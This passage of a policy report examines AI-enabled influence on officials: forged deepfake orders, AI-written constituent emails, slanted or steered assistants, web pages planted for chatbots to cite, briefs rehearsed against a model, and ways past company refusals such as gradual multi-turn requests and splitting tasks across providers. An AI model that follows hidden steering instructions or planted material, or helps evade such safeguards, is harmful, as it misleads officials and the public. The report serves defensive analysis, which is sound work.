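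CORRECTIV found that after attackers took over the account of a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, some of his contacts received a fake invitation link. American officials have been targeted the same way. The targets handed over the codes themselves, and the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) stresses that the attackers did not break the apps' encryption.

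### What each defence proves

Many guides advise people to look for flaws in the fake. Singapore's police noticed that the speakers' lips did not match their words and that all the speech came from one account. But the FBI concedes that AI-generated content is often hard to identify, and these flaws will become rarer as the software improves. Four other defences depend less on how convincing the fake is.

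| Defence | What it proves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Whoever answers that line confirms the message | The number came from the message itself, or an impostor controls the line |
| Agreed code word | The caller knows the secret | Someone has overheard, stolen or guessed it |
| Digitally signed message | Someone with the author's secret key approved this exact text | A thief has the key, or resends an old message |
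| Provenance record | Which device or program made the file, if the signer is trustworthy | The record is missing, or a genuine recording is misleading |

The FBI recommends the first two. A call-back works best on a different system from the original message, because a reply to a hijacked Signal account reaches the hijacker. A code word should not appear in any chat an attacker could read, and using a new one each time is safer.

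A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. The reader still has to know whose public key it is. A date and serial number in the message help expose old orders that someone has resent.

A provenance record is information attached to a photo, video or sound file about how it was made or edited. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) summarises California's timetable for such records. Large AI developers had to start marking their systems' output in mid-2026, large platforms must show the marks from early 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must support records of genuine content from early 2028. An impostor can avoid the marks by using a system that doesn't add them,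 so a file without a record may be real or fake.

### A forged order to the colonel

Military orders have been forged before. In 2022 a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to urge Ukrainians to surrender, but it was so poor that it fooled no one, according to Fortune (2022). A forgery aimed at one officer would probably look more like a recent business fraud. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that three men allegedly got accounting staff to send large payments by impersonating chief executives, to give the requests authority, and lawyers, to reassure the staff.

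Suppose the colonel gets a late-night video call from someone who looks and sounds like his general. The caller orders him to clear the square before dawn, and a supposed military lawyer joins to say the order is lawful. The colonel should end the call and phone headquarters on the number listed in the service's own directory. If the duty officer has no record of the order, the video call was probably fake. A one-time code or a signed written order would help if someone had also compromised the phone line.

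The service must also decide what an officer should do if he tries to confirm an order and nobody answers. If the order is to use force against a crowd, he should wait, as he would for a second officer's consent. But an attacker who knew this rule could block the lines to stop a genuine order, for example while armed men stormed parliament. Standing orders could therefore let the officer defend the building without confirmation. He would need to verify an order to stand down just as carefully, since the attackers might have forged it.

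A military service should log these checks. Otherwise an officer could ignore a genuine order and say he thought it was fake, or obey a suspicious one and say he had checked it.

Even a perfect identity check proves only who gave an order. In a secure call, President Yoon allegedly told Kwak to drag lawmakers out of South Korea's parliament. The call would have passed any identity check, but that would not have made the order lawful.

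### The 2020 experiment with state legislators

Legislators face a different problem, because most of the people who write to them are strangers. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would answer letters written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 7,132 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

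Legislators answered the AI-written emails almost as often as the students' emails, with a gap of about two percentage points overall. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators answered the AI's emails less often, by about four points. Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Current models rarely make errors like that.

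The students also wrote their emails as invented constituents, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could replace the students and that staff had no reliable way to tell whether a constituent existed. It does not show that either kind of email changed a vote, since an office may reply politely to an email that nobody there takes seriously.

Kreps and Kriner argue that letters used to be informative because they took effort to write. People could fake that effort even before language models, but only clumsily. When the US telecoms regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million, but only 6% were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Copies are easy to filter out, but AI can word each comment differently.

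Software that detects AI-written text is a poor substitute. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were close to 90% accurate. If such a detector wrongly flagged 10% of human-written letters, a senator who received 5,000 of them would have 500 mislabeled as AI-written. The detector would also flag letters from real constituents who had used AI to help them write, and miss a forged letter that a person had typed.

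### The emails about Southern California's air

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have gradually moved sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

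A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertised an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. Federal lobbying law does not cover such grassroots campaigns, as an earlier section explained.

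Staff at the air district became suspicious after one email thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

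Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the other emails were unauthorised, although three of five is an alarming proportion. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency would have needed about 100 replies to estimate it to within ten percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have had to contact more than 3,400 people, and those who answered might still have differed from those who did not. Telephone calls would probably have worked better.

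It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that the company offers AI tools but denied using them in this campaign. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 messages would be roughly one for every 25 people contacted. A genuine campaign could plausibly achieve that rate, but it would not explain why some residents knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

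Nobody has shown that the emails changed any votes. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink, who had an obvious reason to credit the platform, said in a sponsored article that it had "made the ultimate difference". The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat of legal action, and many speakers at the meeting worried about costs. The emails could have decided the result only if at least two of the seven opponents would otherwise have supported the rules.

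In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Their request also covered another campaign, in the San Francisco area, in which at least ten residents' names had appeared on letters without their consent. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month. The clearest result so far is a new state law.

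### Identity checks and their costs

California's SB 1159, signed on September 30, 2026, clarifies that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill in the final votes.

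The ban applies only if the forger used AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered its campaign even if every letter had been forged. A ban on submitting comments in someone's name without permission, by any method, would address the harm more directly. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires AI developers to provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these as tools for images, sound and video, so they would be little help with 20,000 emails.

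Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. They said officials might dismiss a real person as a machine, or ask intrusive questions to check. California lets people comment at local public meetings without giving their real names, which protects a tenant who complains about her landlord or an employee who criticises his company.

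Stronger identity checks would keep out more invented constituents, but also more real ones. Asking for a postcode takes seconds, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes a planner who favours such light checks because they put few people off. But an AI system can supply a plausible postcode. Requiring government identification would stop most fakes, but it would also exclude people without documents and create a database that someone might steal.

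A compromise is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. A separate body could confirm that someone lives in the district and issue a single-use code, without telling the agency the person's name. This would stop one person from posing as thousands, provided the body kept its records secure. Residents could still sell their codes or submit comments they didn't believe.

Random checks would burden fewer people. If the senator receives 4,000 emails about the emergency-powers bill, her staff could telephone 200 of the supposed authors, using numbers from a source other than the emails. If many of the people they reached denied writing, the senator would know not to treat the number of emails as a measure of opinion, and could use a poll or a public meeting instead. Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails about a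 gas pipeline and the supposed authors had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

The senator should still read the emails she cannot verify. An interior ministry employee writing under a false name might point out a flaw in the bill, and she can check the claim against the text without knowing who he is.

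## Officials' own AI assistants as a channel of influence

A senator who receives 4,000 emails about one bill may well have an AI assistant summarise them. An AI assistant is any AI system that an official or her staff use for research, summaries, drafting or advice. It can help her deal with outside influence, but it can also be a channel for that influence.

A senator knows that a lobbyist has a client, so she discounts what he tells her. But she or her office chose her AI assistant, so she may not suspect that anyone is behind a slanted answer, and she often consults it before she has made up her mind. The researcher David Rand told 404 Media, in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, that people using an AI model need to keep in mind the motives of whoever created it and wrote its instructions. Lobbying registers, gift rules and identity checks are little help when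 an official consults an assistant herself, because they cover people who approach officials.

An assistant can mislead an official in four main ways.

| Route | Who is behind it | Example in the emergency-powers case |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from training | Often nobody; the model absorbs it from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers | The assistant makes emergency laws sound more routine than they are |
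| Deliberate steering | The developer that built the model, or the operator that set it up for the legislature | Hidden instructions tell the assistant to play down criticism of the interior ministry |
| Planted material | Anyone who can publish web pages | The assistant cites an invented legal institute that supports the bill |
| Submitted arguments | Anyone whose documents the official has to read | The assistant overrates a memo that a lobbyist wrote to impress it |

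*Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even models that seem neutral have systematic political and moral biases. Unintended bias can push thousands of decisions in the same direction, although it is not targeted influence because nobody directs it.

### How many officials use AI

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 answered. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, more than 60% of those who answered had used AI in their judicial work, and 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. The survey may overstate use if judges interested in AI were more willing to answer.

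Judges may also rely on AI without knowing it. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled orders. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on the other. In the Northwestern survey, about 20% of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and 24% had no official policy.

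Use in the American armed forces has grown much faster. The Defense Department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The latest figure is more than 2 million GenAI.mil users in one week (Graham, 2026), from a workforce that Fortune (2026) puts at 3 million soldiers and civilians. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists summarising and analysing policy among the intended uses of the platform's version of ChatGPT, which is approved only for unclassified work.

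Comparable figures for legislatures are hard to find. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would give thousands of them access. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

Legislators also receive material that AI helped to write, including reports from the Pentagon (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If a senator's staff have an AI assistant summarise such a report, a mistaken claim could reach her without anyone having checked it.

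### The Pakistani trial

The best evidence on what an assistant does to officials' work comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it;
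- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 got only the general course.

Judges trained on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, while those who had the tool but took only the general course sent about 25.

Court records were available only by district, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of trained judges. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%) than it would have with no trained judges. The rate of appeals did not rise. These estimates use only one year of records from after the first judges got the tool.

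The researchers also collected about 4,000 of the judges' opinions from before and after the training and used a language model to score their wording for bias against women or in favour of Islam. They found little sign that the assistant had changed either kind of bias. This is reassuring about accidental bias on those two subjects, but the researchers did not test a slanted assistant or measure whether judges sided with the government more often.

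JudgeGPT's design also shows how an operator could slant such a tool. The judges could not see or change its standing instructions. These were harmless, and were mostly to help with legal work and cite only the cases provided. But an operator could have added an instruction to favour the government in tax disputes without the judges seeing it.

Such a slant would matter most when judges handed over the substance of a decision. Judges did this in about a fifth of prompts, for example by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome or to write an order with little input from them.

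### Experiments with slanted assistants

Experiments on members of the public suggest that a slanted assistant can change its users' views. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social questions while an AI tool suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. Participants' views moved towards that side, and most did not notice the slant. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar effect in an experiment with 1,506 people.

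The later study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not stop its suggestions from shifting their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people partly persuade themselves when they write a view down. A judge who accepts an AI-suggested sentence in a draft ruling might be influenced in the same way.

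In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to an official decision. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final choice. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to be liberal or conservative.

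Participants moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it went against their own party. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut their allocation to public safety by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised education by 5.0. Noticing the slant did not reduce its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and no real budget was at stake. An experienced official might resist more, but nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, which a busy official might also do.

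Warnings may work better when they say that the AI favours the opposing political party. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when participants were told beforehand that its training data favoured the other party. However, the chatbot was openly arguing a case, which people can resist more easily than a suggested phrase in their own draft.

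### Steering by a developer or operator

At least one public chatbot has already been steered on a political subject. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. People noticed the change because the replies were so odd. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. The Defense Department has since added a military version of Grok to GenAI.mil.

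The colonel has more to fear from the operator of his assistant than from its developer. His country's defence ministry probably runs the assistant its officers use. If the ministry wants the square cleared, it can influence what the assistant tells him about whether the order is legal. The second officer and the military lawyer may use the same system, so consulting them would add little protection.

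### Web pages written for chatbots

A sender who has no control over an assistant can still publish material for it to find. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm VisionHeight described a network of fake local news sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report". Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports that the network spanned at least 14 American states and 460 pages. Some of the sites dealt with judicial posts.

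These pages repeated hundreds of times, with small variations, that a certain candidate was the stronger choice on housing, taxes or some other issue, so few people would want to read them. The sites' settings specifically allowed the big American AI companies to collect their text, and the sites cited one another to look credible. VisionHeight found that Perplexity had cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it does or whether it changed any votes. The firm did not identify who was behind the network.

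Chatbots can also spread a falsehood even if it was not aimed at them. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the allegation. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach chatbots.

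Lawfare reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard had already found in July 2024 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the same Russian group in about 32% of its tests.

The Talarico video benefited from a data void, a subject with little reliable information available yet. Someone trying to influence a judge can look for a void that lasts. Few people write about revoking broadcasting licences, so if the rival broadcaster can guess what the judge will ask her assistant, it might supply much of what the assistant finds by publishing a few dozen pages. The television station could answer those pages only if it knew that the assistant was using them.

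An assistant that searches only official rulings and statutes largely avoids this problem. The judges in the Northwestern survey were more likely to use specialised legal tools than general chatbots, which gives them some protection. A senator's staff need news and policy research from the open web, so they are more exposed.

### Arguments written to persuade software

Hidden text in court filings is a crude way to influence a court's software, and visible arguments may work better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how such arguments sway AI models, using 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. Another set of 20 models, some of them the same model with different settings, then read one argument from each side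 and picked a winner.

The researchers assigned sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on which model acted as judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases against the weakest.

Reversing the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% of cases for the steadiest models and 58% for the least steady. For the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 11% to 18%. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

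A judge should respond to good arguments, so being persuadable is not a fault in itself. No human judges decided the same cases, so the study cannot show whether AI models are easier to sway than human judges. But the models seem to judge arguments differently from people. They consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. This evidence is limited, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

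Models were often much easier to sway when they read only one side. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. One version of Google's Gemini changed its decision in 7% of cases, and one version of the Chinese model Qwen in 93%. In court the other side will usually file a reply, but a senator's staff may ask an assistant to assess a lobbyist's memo without having received the opposing case.

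A sender can also test drafts on an AI assistant before submitting one, which is impossible with a judge. If the rival broadcaster learns which assistant the judge uses, it can run hundreds of draft briefs through the same model and file the one that most often gets a favorable result. The study did not test how much this would help. The brief might contain nothing hidden or false, so the court would have no obvious reason to punish the broadcaster.

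### Rules and tests for officials' assistants

American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, and recommends that they verify everything AI produces and consider disclosing its use. It also covers procurement and security, but the letter does not mention testing AI tools for slant.

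Verifying an assistant's citations is good protection against invented cases, but it would not reveal that the assistant had cited five real cases for the government and left out five against it. Telling the parties about the assistant's answer before the ruling, as an earlier section suggested, would let them point out such omissions.

Britain's government has announced AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. A court could test an assistant for slant before buying it by asking matched questions that differ only in who benefits. For example, it could ask whether to revoke the licence of a station that supports the government, then ask the same about a station that opposes it. Small slants take many questions to detect. Suppose a fair assistant favours the government on half of all evenly balanced questions, and a slanted one does so on 55%. The court would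 need about 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Suttle and Lillis want anyone evaluating legal AI to measure and disclose how persuadable it is, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*.

These tests would miss a hidden instruction that applied to only one case. The court should therefore also see the assistant's full instructions and be told whenever the operator changes them.

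Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful, ideologically neutral language models, and his order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A government can use such a requirement to remove a slant or to impose its own. Courts and legislatures should test models themselves, since part of their job is to check the executive.

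Logs help investigators find out what went wrong. The researchers in Pakistan could tell how often judges delegated decisions only because JudgeGPT kept a record of every chat. A useful log would also include the assistant's instructions, its model version and the web pages it used, because a judge's questions alone would not show whether the assistant was steering her. But those questions also reveal her doubts, so someone trying to influence her would find the log more useful than almost anything a data broker sells. The court should hold the logs itself, delete them after a fixed period and keep them from the government.

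An official could also consult several AI models, which works best if they make different mistakes. A second model from another company may have different instructions, so it could expose steering by the first model's developer. It would be less useful against planted web pages, since both models may find the same pages when they search, as the Talarico case suggests. It may also not help much against a carefully rehearsed brief, because the models in Suttle and Lillis's study rated the same advocate weakest. If the models disagree, the official has a good reason to investigate, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

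Finally, officials can reach a tentative decision before they consult an assistant. This does not prevent influence, since the participants in Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment did it and were still swayed, but it makes a change of mind easier to examine. If the judge writes down her provisional view and her reasons, she can later identify which argument changed her mind and check whether it appears in the parties' filings. If it does not, she should put it to the parties before relying on it. The colonel has less time, but he can write down his doubts about the order and discuss them with a lawyer who has not consulted the same assistant.

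## Limits on AI systems that produce influence campaigns

Courts and legislatures can test the AI assistants that officials use, but they have no control over the ones that people use to write to those officials. The companies that build AI systems have some control, because they can train their models to refuse requests and can close the accounts of people who misuse them. But they first have to distinguish covert influence campaigns from ordinary politics, often based on a single request.

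### Six requests about one senator

Suppose an AI company wants to protect the undecided senator in the emergency-powers case without stopping voters from writing to her. It receives six requests that all name her.

| Request | Private data about her | False identity | Hidden sender | Coordinated and large | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voter wants help with a letter about how the bill would affect her brother, a journalist | No | No | No | No | Yes |
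| A campaign group wants to turn 500 members' own notes into letters for them to send | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A registered lobbyist wants a memo that fits the senator's past votes and speeches | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The security company wants 500 letters from invented voters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A consultant whom the interior ministry secretly pays wants a policy brief to send under his own name | No | No | Yes | No | No |
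| A man wants a signed letter that uses her son's medical records to play on her fears | Yes | No | No | No | No |

False identity, a hidden sender and the use of private data sort these six requests correctly. A named target is useless as a criterion, because everyone who writes to the senator has one. Scale is not much better, because the campaign group's 500 letters come from real people who hold the views in them, while the consultant can mislead the senator with a single brief.

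Even these criteria need exceptions. A civil servant who sends the senator an unsigned warning about the bill hides his name, but she can see that it is missing, and he is not secretly working for anyone. A good rule would let people withhold their names but not pose as someone else or conceal who is paying them.

The criteria are also the same for every office. An honest, signed letter to the judge in the licence case would pass all of them, but it would still be an improper ex parte communication. An AI assistant could warn the writer and suggest asking the court whether she may file a brief.

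A harder problem is that the AI system has only the information the user gives it. The consultant has no reason to mention the ministry, so his request looks just like one from an independent analyst. OpenAI (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

### What the companies forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers models anyone can download.

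| | Deception about the sender | Lobbying and campaigning | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars deceit and impersonation | Bars both | Bars profiling people's private or sensitive information without permission |
| Anthropic | Bars fake personas and hidden sponsors | Allows both if they are honest | Bars files on people meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them |
| Google | Bars deceptive impersonation and false claims that only a human made something | No specific rule | Bars tracking people without their consent |
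| Meta | Bars impersonation, fake engagement and passing off AI output as human | No specific rule | Bars collecting sensitive information without a legal right to it |

OpenAI's ban on lobbying is the broadest of these rules, but the company does not define lobbying. Read literally, the ban might cover a voter who wants help with a letter to her senator. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, which excludes messages about a bill before the Senate. The same page forbids fake voter letters. It also forbids individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one before sending it.

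Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on lobbying. An earlier version of its policy prohibited customers from using its models to lobby officials at all. In *Usage policy update* (2025), the company explained that this ban had also blocked legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. It replaced the ban with narrower ones on deception and on targeting voters. The current policy no longer has a separate rule against targeting voters.

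Anthropic's policy comes closest to protecting officials in particular. It forbids users from hiding who sponsors messages meant to influence "officials, or other decision-makers", which would cover the consultant's single brief. It also forbids sending public officials large numbers of automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. But none of the four companies gives extra protection to a judge with a pending case or an officer awaiting orders.

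OpenAI and Anthropic can relax some of their restrictions for government customers, subject to conditions and safeguards. Governments have legitimate uses for these exceptions, such as intelligence analysis. But a government can also be the sender of an influence campaign, and the colonel's own defence ministry might qualify for an exception.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI measures dangerous abilities in its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI committed not to release a model that scored "high" on any of these until safeguards had lowered the score. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

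OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on risks that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

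Deceiving one senator would rarely cause harm on that scale, so the change fits the framework's new purpose. But the replacement measures mostly depend on recognising misuse after a model is released. A persuasion test before release does not require anyone to guess a user's motives. If OpenAI published the results of such tests, courts and legislatures would at least know when a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

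### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm" to them or someone else. The Act has also banned systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

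The harm threshold would be easiest to meet in the colonel's case. If an AI-written forgery led him to send troops against peaceful demonstrators, people would probably be hurt. In the judge's case, the television station's staff could lose their jobs. The senator's case is harder, because the harm from an emergency law might be spread across a country and appear only months later. A regulator might also struggle to show that she would have voted differently without the influence campaign.

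The ban does not cover honest persuasion, however well an AI system has tailored it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a ministry could argue that the Act does not apply to its own campaign.

### How often models refuse

Companies enforce their policies partly by training models to refuse. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say they train models on human feedback partly to make prohibited output less likely.

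Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. The company gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, where a user built up an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

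A 6% failure rate matters if a sender can keep trying. If the failures were independent, someone who held ten such conversations with Opus would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Anthropic might detect the attempts through its monitoring and close the account first.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The refusals were therefore preventing the models from doing work they were largely able to do.

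Older tests of other companies' models were less encouraging. In 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London gave 13 models 2,200 requests for material that could be used in a British election disinformation campaign. Most models broadly complied, and the few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections.

These tests concerned elections and public opinion rather than private approaches to a judge, an officer or a legislator. A company could test for such approaches with requests like the six about the senator, and count both the dishonest requests its model accepts and the honest ones it refuses.

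In at least one public case, ChatGPT refused to help target a named leader. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, which suggests that the wider effort did not depend on ChatGPT's help with planning.

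### Closing accounts

Companies can also review all of an account's activity, which may reveal a purpose that no single request shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation whose accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from one to six, and few score above two. It gave the Russian operation a five and the Iranian one a four, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026).

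The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. The operators also used ChatGPT for internal reports that discussed pay, hiring and firing. These reports helped OpenAI conclude that the operators controlled the think tank.

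The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been placing articles for more than a year by the time OpenAI exposed it.

Both groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Much of the Russian think tank's research came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Banning the accounts did not remove those employees or the invented journalists' contacts with editors.

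Neither operation is known to have tried to sway an official in private, but other campaigns do target officials. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites a person familiar with US intelligence who said Russian actors were trying to discredit individual American lawmakers who had supported Ukraine.

Enforcement against American campaigns has been inconsistent. In an early test, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes, although OpenAI's rules forbade applications for political campaigning. Current models might respond differently.

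In January 2024, OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The chatbot told users that it was an AI tool, unlike many of the messages that companies fail to catch.

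### Divided tasks and downloadable models

A sender can hide a campaign's purpose by dividing the work among AI systems from different companies. One system might summarise a senator's speeches, another draft a letter from a worried nurse, and a third translate the letter. Each company would see only an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one model, and notes that different models may serve different stages of an operation.

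Companies could partly close this gap by telling one another about the fake identities and websites they find. Sharing users' conversations would reveal more, but it would expose many innocent people's political views, including those of officials who use the same systems.

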